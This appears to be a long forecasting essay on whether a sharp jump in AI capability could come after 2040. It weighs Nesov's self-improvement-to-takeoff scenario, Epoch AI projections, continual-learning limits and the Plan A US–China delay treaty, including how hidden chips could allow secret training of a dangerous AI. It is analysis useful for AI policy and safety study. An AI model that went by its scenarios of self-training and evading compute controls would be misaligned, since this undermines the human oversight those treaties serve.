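After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, Elon Musk welcomed the world to the "Singularity". NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports LeCun's reply that AI still cannot drive a car in all conditions, even though companies have billions of hours of training data and most 17-year-olds learn to do so in 20 hours.

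One objection is that a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours has already had 17 years of training, or about 100,000 waking hours. A billion hours of driving footage is 50 million times as much experience as 20 hours, but 10,000 times as much as 100,000 hours, so the gap is much smaller but still very large. Even this comparison slightly overstates the gap, because much of the footage shows nearly the same uneventful road and people inherit a good deal from evolution.

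Self-driving cars also suggest how much companies can achieve despite the gap. Fortune reported in November that Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week and, by Waymo's own analysis, are involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. In the same month, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. With enough data, a company can cover almost every common situation in training, but unusual ones still cause problems.

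Sutskever similarly complains that language models excel at particular tasks but fail when the setting changes. Large models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, as GPT-3 did in 2020, but they do so much more easily when their training data contain something similar. Byrnes suspects that the data now cover so much that models are seldom given anything really new. If so, scaling makes the weakness show up less often but doesn't remove it.

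Adding continual learning would not help much if the learning were slow. A reader of Astral Codex Ten calculated that if an agent learned 100 times more slowly than a person, colleagues would have to show it a task 500 to 1,000 times instead of five or ten. A developer could pool what thousands of copies learned from similar work, but that would not teach any of them how one office wants its reports done.

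### Invention beyond the training data

Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Researchers have begun to build models of roughly this kind, such as the one in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). But far less digital text survives from before 1911 than the modern web provides, so these models are likely to be much weaker than the leading ones, and their failure would show little about what a strong model could do.

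*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested an easier task, recognising a new idea. The researchers gave a 20-billion-parameter model pairs of theories, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's aether, or dark energy and grey dust, and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names, but only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when every name was replaced. It scored 100% on relativity in both conditions because the theory's best-known formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called.

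The model apparently remembered which theories had won and could not identify them from their content. The experiment was small, with 60 trials in each condition, and the model was much weaker than the best models of 2026. Two of the five pairs were invented, and accuracy on those fell from 83% to 25%. Because those pairs had no history to remember, the names must also have helped the model in some other way.

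### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics provides better evidence, because AI solved problems whose answers nobody knew. In March the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks, and he called it an advance in "creative problem solving" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In May OpenAI announced that its model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. In August Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis when a staff member asked it to, but had improved a lower bound on the share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the hypothesis.

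In the same month, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) judged AI models nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. Alpöge released his proof of the full hypothesis a little over three months after Anthropic's post. Only a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035, according to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Alpöge's account in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* is the best evidence of who contributed what. He guided the work towards a simple setting in which two different ideas combined, and then to a similar situation in the real problem. The proof descends from an argument the mathematician Stepanov used on an easier counterpart of the hypothesis. That argument relies on multiplicity, roughly how many times the same root counts, and it is hard to find an equivalent in whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude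 looked for a substitute in a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested that for a sum over numbers up to X, the chain should be √X steps long. Alpöge says there were dozens of such moments, and he expected this one to astonish other mathematicians.

On this account, Claude did much more than fill in the details. But it worked with known mathematical tools, and Byrnes already thinks language models are good at combining familiar ideas in new ways. The proof shows that combining known ideas can go much further than most people expected, though not that Claude could invent a concept as new as the matrix was in the 1800s. The lack of that deeper kind of invention is therefore less of an obstacle.

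Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, wrote two days after the release that current AI could not have produced the proof without Alpöge, and that he had heard of no new techniques or concepts in it. It was too early to tell whether there were any, because hardly anybody could read the proof. It is about 60,000 pages long, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Marcus had repeated Alpöge's figure of 250,000, which Alpöge then admitted was a joke. A much shorter version, with 76,000 lines of Lean instead of 17 million, appeared on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with computer checks. If the proof contains new ideas, mathematicians may be able to extract them from that version.

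Marcus's more important point is that few other fields can check answers so easily. Claude and Alpöge relied on Lean and its library, mathlib, which contains more than two million lines of mathematics that at least hundreds of people wrote over several years. Checking matters because errors normally compound over a long chain of steps. But if a program catches each error immediately and the AI can retry the step, an AI that gets 90% of steps right finishes a 20-step chain almost every time, in about 22 attempts at individual steps.

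Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. He and Marcus agree more than their tone suggests that the methods are limited to testable work, but they disagree about how much work is testable. Marcus is thinking of medicine, business and robotics, where checking is hard, while Yudkowsky is thinking of AI research, much of which developers can test by training a model and measuring the result.

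The proof also gives Marcus some support he could have claimed, since Claude succeeded by working with a program that follows explicit rules, the sort of combination he has recommended. But Anthropic did this by giving an existing language model a tool, so adding this missing ingredient may not require a breakthrough on the scale of the transformer.

Willison also reports that the mathematician Terence Tao expects a similar division of labour in what he calls "big mathematics", with people doing the creative parts and AI doing most of the technical work. Company projects rarely need an idea on the scale of general relativity, but they do need somebody to notice when the plan no longer makes sense, and no equivalent of Lean can check that.

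### Whether companies can manage without a breakthrough

A common reply to Byrnes is that language models have not learned by imitation alone for some time. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer even if no person has ever produced it, and the Riemann proof cannot be a copy of a human proof because none existed. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that models can only repeat their training data, but it does not address learning during use, because developers also stop reinforcement learning before they release a model. Byrnes believes that nobody can turn this stage of training into real continual learning, though he did not try to prove that in his post.

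Some people think frequent retraining can substitute for continual learning. Baseten (2026), which sells services for running and adapting AI models, considers the problem essentially solved for specialised tasks. It argues that a company can retrain the model when the data change, and that ten rounds of training on 100,000 examples differ little in practice from one round on a million. Another reader of Astral Codex Ten adds that the leading laboratories release a new model every couple of months anyway. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* accepts that a laboratory could get very powerful coding agents by collecting successful coding sessions and adding them to the training of a monthly release, but argues that this is not a substitute for continual learning.

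Retraining works well for knowledge that many customers share, such as a new programming language, but badly for knowledge specific to one project. A model that its developer updates every two months could learn from a three-month project only once or twice while the project was still running, whereas a new employee can learn from a mistake by the next morning. Each customer would also need its own version of the model and would have to retrain it whenever the developer released a better one. Notes can hold many of these private facts, but some knowledge about an organisation is too intricate to write down, probably including a good part of what its experienced managers know.

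Scott Alexander, in a reply in Astral Codex Ten, accepts that current methods may fall short of AGI. He argues that a leading laboratory has no reason to risk its money on other methods while scaling still produces results. If scaling stops working, he predicts "a few months of confusion" while the laboratories try out the proposals they already have, after which progress will continue from where it left off. He concludes that the best forecast is to extend the current trend, even for people who think language models cannot become AGI.

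The move to reasoning models is decent evidence for this, because it kept OpenAI's models improving when, by the company's perplexity figures, the first stage of training brought little improvement. Investors are also already funding a search for new methods. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 new research laboratories that raised $23 billion over two years. That is about $11.5 billion a year, while Alphabet alone expects to allocate about $205 billion to AI infrastructure and other projects in 2026, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). The search could therefore grow many times over if the largest companies joined it in earnest.

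Alexander's "a few months" is the weak point because it assumes that one of the existing proposals will work. His own list of landmarks has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning. Another wait that long is unlikely, since far fewer people and far less computing power were available then, but money alone does not guarantee a discovery. A stall could also frighten investors and shrink research budgets just when laboratories needed a new idea.

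A stall might also be hard to notice, because progress could continue on work with checkable answers while slowing on work that requires judgement, which is roughly the pattern METR found in November. A laboratory whose revenue was still growing several-fold a year because of its coding agents would not notice a stall, and would have little reason to look for a method that improved judgement. Alexander's argument is a good reason to expect a quick response to a general slowdown, but a weaker reason to expect one to a gap that customers tolerate.

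AI could do more of the search for better methods. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in a November post that AI could drive advances in training methods as early as 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*. He also called on developers to agree on limits they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI's behaviour. If they agreed, a laboratory might find a better method and choose not to scale it up.

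## Ways a jump in capability could come after 2040

A long stall, or an agreement to hold back, could push the next sharp rise in AI's abilities into the 2040s. People who talk about a jump after 2040 may mean that the *next* jump will come only then, or that *some* jump will come then, whatever happens earlier. Somebody who expects superintelligence in 2029 could well accept the second claim, but not the first.

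The chance that the next jump comes after 2040 can be very different from the chance that at least one jump does. Suppose there is a 25% chance that no jump happens by 2040 and, in that case, a 60% chance that one comes later. The chance that the next jump comes after 2040 is then 0.25 × 0.6, or 15%. Suppose also that if a jump does happen by 2040, there is a 40% chance of another one afterwards. That adds 0.75 × 0.4, or 30%, so the chance of at least one jump after 2040 is 45%. These numbers are only for illustration, but the second probability is always at least as high as the first.

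A jump has to be much faster than the trend before it, so it also depends on how fast AI was already improving. The length of the technical tasks AI can complete is now growing about tenfold a year, and very little would count as a jump if that pace continued. If progress slowed to a very low rate in the 2030s, a return to the pace of 2026 would be enough. Most scenarios for a jump in the 2040s therefore begin with a slowdown, whether because chips run short, researchers get stuck or governments intervene.

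### AI that thinks fast and learns slowly

Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, gives the most detailed scenario of this kind in *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (2026). He asks how long it could take to get from recursive self-improvement (RSI) to a takeoff, the point at which AI rapidly surpasses human ability.

Companies now train models on practice tasks with automatic graders. Nesov expects that between 2028 and 2032 AI will be able to do this for itself, by finding a gap in its abilities, writing practice tasks to fill it, and training the next model on them. Such a system could eventually learn any skill, so Nesov counts it as AGI. He thinks it would be about as capable as a very clever person.

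This AI would think 100 to 1,000 times as fast as people, but it would gain lasting new skills only when a new model was trained, which takes weeks or months. Automating the researchers would not shorten the training time much, because most of it is spent on computation. A smaller model would train faster, but Nesov thinks it would be too weak to do the research. Chips that generate text faster wouldn't help either, since training would still need the same number of operations.

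The wait matters because inventions build on one another. Suppose an invention takes a chain of 60 ideas, and a model has to be trained on each one before it can produce the next. If each round of training takes two months, the chain takes ten years, however fast the model runs between rounds. Nesov therefore doubts that the AGI of 2028 to 2032 would find a better way of learning much sooner than people would. With 1,000 times the compute, a two-month round might take an hour and a half, and the whole chain less than four days.

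Nesov does not think the world can build that much compute soon. He expects total compute to keep growing quickly until about 2032, when companies will be retiring old chips almost as fast as they install new ones. Transistors are no longer shrinking much, so producing more compute takes more of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and one Dutch company makes them all. His earlier post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that the largest model of 2031 will need 2 × 10²⁹ operations and a data centre drawing 10 gigawatts. A thousand times that power is 10 terawatts, roughly three times the world's current electricity use.

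Robots could eventually remove this limit. Once AGI makes robots useful for most work, manufacturers would convert to building them, as the chip industry converted to AI after ChatGPT. At first, manufacturers would depend on human workers and existing factories. But once enough robots could do the building, the industry could keep growing without more people. If it doubled every year, it would be about 1,000 times as large after ten years, and so would the supply of chips.

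| Step in the scenario | Nesov's dates |
|---|---|
| AI can train its own successors without help | 2028–2032 |
| That AI makes robots useful for most work | 2030–2034 |
| Robot-run industry can supply as much compute as human industry | 2034–2039 |
| Training rounds are 10 times faster | 2038–2043 |
| Training rounds are 100 times faster | 2042–2047 |
| Training rounds are 1,000 times faster | 2044–2050 |

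At the full thousandfold speed-up, AI could do centuries of research in months and find a method for learning during use. Superintelligence would follow quickly. Nesov thinks the method would probably be found before AI reaches that speed, between 2040 and 2045, and almost certainly by 2050.

Nesov meant this as an upper limit, the date by which a takeoff should happen even if nobody has a good new idea first, though several readers took it as a forecast. A breakthrough could come at any time, and he gives a takeoff a 50% chance by 2032. He gives no probability for after 2040. If the other 50% were spread evenly over the years from 2033 to 2050, about 28% would fall after 2040.

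The scenario also better supports a further jump after 2040 than a first jump that late. In it, AI is already as capable as very clever people by 2040, and robots can run much of industry. Most people would say a jump had happened well before the takeoff.

### How firm the dates are

One commenter on the post doubted that growth in chip supply would slow. Nvidia has published plans for faster chips up to 2028, and further improvements in packaging and memory should follow. The commenter also expected TSMC, which makes most advanced chips and is now short of factory space, to plan better for 2028, and noted that Google and Chinese companies are expanding too. Nesov replied that newer chips need more time on EUV machines for every wafer (the disc of silicon from which chips are cut). Yearly global compute output may therefore grow little faster than the number of these machines. Better planning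 by TSMC would not change that, so the chip part of the argument holds up reasonably well, though it does little to show how fast the supply of EUV machines could grow if customers offered enough money.

Other readers thought Nesov underrated investors. They argued that investors and governments paid for data centres long before these earned a profit, and could do the same for robots. One reader said that robotics is already a $50 billion industry, five times its size 20 years ago, and that optimists expect it to reach $2.5 trillion by 2035. Nesov answered that this forecast is close to his own timetable, in which robotics reaches the size of the car industry, with sales of $2 trillion to $3 trillion a year, between 2034 and 2039.

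Robotics has grown too slowly in the past to give much support to either timetable. A fivefold rise in 20 years is a doubling every eight or nine years, but getting from $50 billion to $2.5 trillion by 2035 would take a doubling about every 19 months. Much of the current demand for humanoid robots is also for education and research rather than for work that businesses need done. According to Financial Times figures quoted by a reader, about 85% of them are sold in China, where those uses account for about three quarters of demand.

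Nesov's dates for the 2040s depend most on the one-year doubling time, which nobody has observed in any heavy industry. If robot-run industry doubled every two years instead, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold, and the last date in the table would fall between 2054 and 2059. If it doubled every six months, that date would fall between 2039 and 2044.

The scenario also requires a training round to speed up in proportion to the number of chips. But a model learns through a long series of updates, each building on the last, and beyond some point extra chips do little to speed up a single update. AI in the 2040s might therefore be able to run many chains of research in parallel without finishing any one of them much faster. Nesov's argument rests entirely on the length of the chain, so this could weaken his upper limit considerably.

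Better algorithms could have the opposite effect by shortening training rounds long before robots do. One reader quoted Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI can easily learn to make training more efficient because the result is easy to measure. Patel's example is the company Magic, which says it matched leading open models using half the compute that GPT-3 took in 2020. Nesov replied that better judgement about experiments doesn't help if a model can absorb the results only at the slow pace of training. That answers the point about judgement, but a training run that needs less compute also finishes sooner.

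The size of this effect could decide whether the takeoff falls before or after 2040. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction of progress from 2012 to 2023 explains a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency, or slightly more than a doubling every year. At that rate, better algorithms would cut the computation needed for training 1,000-fold in a little over nine years. Starting between 2028 and 2032, they would reach that point between 2037 and 2041, even with no additional robots. Companies have mostly used such gains to train bigger models, but an AI held back by slow learning would have good reason to use them to finish training sooner.

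The best reply to this came from a participant in the discussion, who argued that more than 90% of algorithmic progress comes from having more compute to experiment with, so progress in algorithms would slow down along with growth in chips. The recent speed-up at Anthropic, most of which METR attributes to AI, is some evidence against that. But the company's stock of chips was still growing at the time, so the speed-up doesn't show what happens when the stock stops growing.

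### A long search for a new method

Nesov's scenario requires current methods to reach AGI by about 2032. A late jump could also happen if those methods stall before then and researchers spend many years looking for something better. Nesov explored this possibility in a 2025 post, *Slowdown After 2028*. He started from the growth in the compute that companies use for the first stage of training, which is about 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2028, or 2,000-fold over the six years.

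Growth that fast requires ever larger budgets. Nesov argued that if AI does not become a huge commercial success by about 2029, budgets will stop growing, and compute will increase only as fast as chips get cheaper, at about 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase would then take about 22.5 years, until around 2050. In the discussion of *Slowdown After 2028*, he and a reader agreed that budgets would probably still grow a little, which would raise compute growth to 1.55-fold a year and move the date to about 2045.

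Another reader thought this might be too optimistic. Chips get cheaper because chip companies spend heavily on research, and much of that spending would stop growing if sales of AI chips did. If chips improved 1.2-fold a year and budgets stayed flat, the second 2,000-fold increase would take 42 years, until 2070.

In this scenario, a new method could produce a sharp jump even if it were no better than the transformer. If the compute available for a large training run grows 1.55-fold a year, it would be about 190 times as great in 2040 as in 2028. Developers could use all of it on the new method as soon as they knew how to scale it up. Progress in the 2030s would also have been slow, so any large gain would stand out. A jump after a long search might therefore look more sudden than any so far.

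Nesov wrote that he did not particularly expect this scenario but couldn't confidently rule it out, and events have since made it less likely. The scenario assumed that training models to reason might mostly draw out abilities they already had instead of creating new ones, which is hard to reconcile with AI's mathematical results in 2026. It also assumed that AI might not earn enough to justify larger budgets, but by that autumn Anthropic alone had annualized revenue of $67 billion.

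Earlier claims that AI progress was stalling have also held up poorly. In December 2025, *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) argued that compute was growing 10- to 100-fold while accuracy barely moved, and that the next leap would come from more efficient models instead of bigger ones. In the following year, AI went from hours-long to week-long tasks and proved the Riemann hypothesis. Daniel Kokotajlo said in a July 2026 interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that people have named many barriers to deep learning, and AI has got past each within a couple of years. He thinks the best remaining candidate is that models need far more data than people do, but that this matters less for AI research, where developers can generate as much data as they like.

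AI products could also keep improving while the underlying methods stall. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* finds that even if progress slows sharply, companies could still get more out of AI by finding new ways to build existing systems into products. The 2030s could therefore look like a period of steady progress, and a jump in the 2040s would start from the higher level those products had reached.

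The probability of this route is roughly the chance that current methods stall short of AGI times the chance that no method as important as the transformer appears by 2040. Lindy's law, counting from the transformer, puts the second chance at 39%. A 50% chance of a stall then gives about a 20% chance of a search lasting past 2040, while a 20% chance of a stall, which seems more reasonable after 2026, gives 8%. Neither estimate includes the extra effort companies would put into the search if scaling failed, or the years it might take to turn a discovery into a working product.

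### Deliberate delay

Governments could also deliberately delay a jump in capability. In *AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the agreement, it would have arrived in 2030. The team calls its proposal Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Thomas Larsen, who led the work, described the aim in Axios as spreading the change over many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year.

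Hamamoto (2026) describes the scenario in *What Is AI 2040?* In 2029 both countries declare where their chips are, admit each other's inspectors and pause new training runs. Research resumes in 2030 under shared rules. Companies have to publish how they train their models, and they make progress mainly by using more compute, because governments can switch off a data centre but cannot take back a leaked algorithm. In 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and both countries hold it at that level for five years while these AIs work on how to make a superintelligence trustworthy. A cautious build-up to superintelligence begins in 2040.

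The agreement depends on each side being able to check the other. In *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for the plan, reports the team's estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips. This is feasible because few companies design advanced chips, few factories make them, and most are in enormous data centres. A government could hide the rest and secretly train a dangerous AI on them, but the team calculates that the training would take more than a decade.

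Alexander gives several reasons why such a delay could not last for many decades. Arms treaties tend to collapse, and he points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The hidden chips would eventually be enough to train a dangerous AI. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving until a university laboratory could train one, and then inspectors could not check everyone. The delay would also deprive the world of AI's help against wars and pandemics. But he thinks these reasons would be much weaker if people came to trust the AIs that keep the peace between countries, and that superintelligence could then wait until 2100 if the AIs advised it.

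A delay of this kind tends to make the eventual jump bigger. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if the agreement broke down after some years, companies would resume the race with 10 or even 100 times as much compute as at the start, so everything would happen faster. In the scenario, according to Hamamoto, 2,800 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent make up 0.001% of the world's compute when the agreement begins, which implies a total of about 280 million. By 2034 the total is 60 billion, more than 200 times as much. To reduce this risk, the team proposes that each country build its new data centres where the other can seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the agreement failed, the owner would destroy its chips before the other side could take them.

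Even so, the first jump in Plan A comes before 2040. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 50% in 2032 alone, and only 8% of Americans are still in paid work by 2036 or 2037. AI goes from roughly its present level to that of the best experts within nine years, which people would surely call a jump. The scenario is therefore better evidence for a further jump after 2040 than for a first one.

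A stricter pause might also postpone the first jump. In the replies to the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant proposed letting algorithms improve while tightly restricting the supply of compute, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years. That would last until between 2044 and 2059 if it started in 2029. The scenario also includes Plan S, a complete halt, which some supporters hope would last more than 25 years. Another participant objected that limits on data centres would fail if somebody published an algorithm efficient enough to run a dangerous AI on modest hardware. Researchers have published most of the field's breakthroughs, including the transformer, and Plan A would require them to publish more. The plan's defenders replied that most algorithmic progress depends on compute, and that the plan includes measures to slow that progress. If they are wrong, a breakthrough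 could end the delay early with a sudden jump.

The authors think such an agreement is unlikely. Rodriguez and Cox give their probability for Plan A or something like it as 5 to 20%. Hamamoto, citing one of the scenario's supplements, gives a range of 3 to 15% across five of the authors, with 25 to 50% for an all-out race. The midpoints of the authors' ranges for all the other plans leave about 10% for everything else, including a halt. These estimates are not very stable. Soon after the scenario came out, Lawfare asked Kokotajlo why he had already changed his. Some objectors think such agreements never happen. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, replies "Not with that attitude", which is a fair reason to try but doesn't improve the odds much.

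### The case against a late first jump

For the first jump to come after 2040, some of the fastest trends in technology would have to slow down within a few years. In a 2025 podcast, Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, and Edelman, its head of data, extended the trends that Epoch AI measures by about 15 years and described the most likely outcome at each stage.

Training compute had been growing fivefold a year, partly because companies let each training run last longer, which they cannot do indefinitely. Without longer runs, Edelman estimated that it would grow 2.5- to 3-fold a year. Edelman still expected the largest run at the end of the decade to use about 10²⁹ operations, 1,000 times as many as in 2025. These estimates are slightly inconsistent, because even at threefold a year a thousandfold increase would take until late 2031, though companies could close the gap by devoting a larger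 share of their chips to a single run. Edelman expected a model that size to write nearly all code and to have solved at least one famous problem in mathematics or physics with human guidance.

Sevilla then reasoned that the hardest remaining mental tasks, such as keeping track of a strategy over a long period, might take another hundredfold increase in compute. Building that much would be slower because lead times are growing, as Epoch AI has described. He estimated 2034 for AI that can do every mental task as cheaply as a person. Edelman did about as much calculation and estimated 2035. They expected the economy to be growing at about 10% a year by then.

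Robots would come next. Edelman imagined companies spending $100 billion on a first million robots at $100,000 each, then $1 trillion, then $10 trillion for 100 million, all within about three years. That brings the scenario to 2038, within Nesov's range of dates for robot-run industry. Edelman said the forecast stops working by 2040 because the world would have changed too much to project anything.

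The projection was too slow in the part that can already be checked. Edelman said it would not be that surprising if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis within five years, and AI did so in little more than one. The two thought AI companies could perhaps double their revenue every year until 2030, but Anthropic's has lately grown several times faster than that. METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled also suggests the projection was too slow. If the dates for the 2030s are wrong, they are more likely to be too late than too early, unless something interrupts the trends.

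But this was only the most likely path, and the median can be later. Sevilla said his own median was perhaps a decade later, which puts it around 2044. Edelman's was closer to 2035, with a 90% chance that AI would do all mental tasks between 2027 and 2045 or 2050. A smooth curve fitted to Edelman's numbers gives about a 15 to 20% chance that this happens after 2040. The projection is a good argument that large changes will come before 2040, but Sevilla, one of the two people who made it, thought in 2025 that full automation of mental work would more likely than not come after that.

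Sevilla and Edelman also described a branch, similar to Nesov's long slowdown, in which progress slows drastically around 2030. In their main scenario, better algorithms come mostly from experiments, so if compute growth fell to a tenth of its present rate, algorithmic progress would too. They disagree with Nesov mainly about whether AI will already be doing most mental work when a slowdown arrives, and less about how the slowdown would work. The events of 2026 favour Sevilla and Edelman's view.

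Their reasoning is fairly favourable to a further jump in the 2040s. They expected growth to speed up between 2035 and 2045, as AI and robots take over more of the economy. They thought the pace would depend on how quickly companies can build robots, how much extra research labour achieves, and how much intelligence beyond the human level helps. On the last point, Sevilla guessed that if everyone were as intelligent as the mathematician John von Neumann, progress might be twice as fast but would not be 100 times as fast.

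He also noted that the sun gives off about 10¹⁴ times as much energy as people use. At today's growth of 2 to 3% a year, energy use would take more than 1,000 years to reach the sun's output, and at 30% a year it would take about 120 years. An earlier jump would therefore leave physical room for a later one, though people might no longer be able to measure the later jump.

At the other extreme, the 2023 essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* bases its forecast partly on the cost of computing. A commenter summarised this step as a 16% chance that computers will be able to do enough calculation for AGI at $25 an hour, assuming that imitating a single firing of a connection in the brain takes 1 to 10 million operations. The commenter then asked why, if neurons are so efficient, AI already does better than people at so many tasks. That objection is much stronger now that models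 do week-long technical tasks without imitating neurons, so the estimate is mainly of historical interest.

### What each kind of evidence leaves for after 2040

Very few forecasts directly address a jump after 2040, so the table gives the closest estimate from each. For most, that is the chance that AI will not have passed some milestone by the end of 2040. The figures for Edelman, Nesov and the long search are the estimates worked out above.

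| Evidence | What the forecast is about | Date | Chance left for after 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | October 2023 | About 65%, including never |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI for desk work is on sale | Spring 2026 | About 60%, plus 20% for not before 2100 |
| METR's tests, extrapolated | AI does month-long technical tasks, 80% success | November 2026 | No probability; dates run from 2028 to 2036 |
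| AI at work in AI companies | Pace of progress at Anthropic | November 2026 | No probability; the pace has already doubled |
| AI Futures Project (Halstead) | Automated Coder exists | August 2026 | Under 20% |
| Erdil | AI does all remote work | April 2025 | Over 50% |
| Edelman | AI does every mental task as cheaply as people | 2025 | About 15–20% |
| Sevilla | Same as Edelman | 2025 | Over 50% |
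| Lindy's law | Next method as important as the transformer | 2026 | 39%, or 13–53% with other starting points |
| Nesov | Takeoff to superintelligence | 2026 | At most 50%; about 28% if spread evenly |
| Long search | Current methods stall and nothing replaces them by 2040 | 2026 | About 8–20% |
| Plan A | Governments delay superintelligence to 2040 or later | July 2026 | 3–20% |

The milestones differ widely. An Automated Coder only has to replace software engineers, while AI Impacts asked about every task, including physical ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI covers only desk work but has to be commercially available. The Lindy's law estimate is for an invention, which might come years before it has any effect, and the Plan A row gives the chance of a political decision.

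AI might also reach the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI without a jump, for example in 2045 after two decades of steady improvement. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of AI overtaking people at every task. If the institute's experts had the same expectation, their 60% chance of AGI between 2040 and 2100 would include about a 12% chance of AGI followed by such a speed-up. A jump could still come before AGI, but neither group was asked about that.

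For these reasons, an average of the last column would not be a meaningful probability. It would also depend on how many rows each argument gets. The long-search row uses the 39% from Lindy's law, so an average would count that figure twice, and giving each of the law's three starting points its own row would add even more weight to the law. The same few people produced both the Automated Coder forecast and Plan A. Some of the forecasts are also years older than others.

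Some rows have to be combined differently because one depends on another. Halstead's forecast assumes that companies go as fast as they can, while Plan A is about what happens if they don't. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a lasting agreement, and that the chance of superintelligence coming after 2040 is 80% with an agreement and 15% without one. The overall chance is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 22%. Averaging the 10% and the 15% would give 12.5%, which is too low because the chance is 15% even without an agreement.
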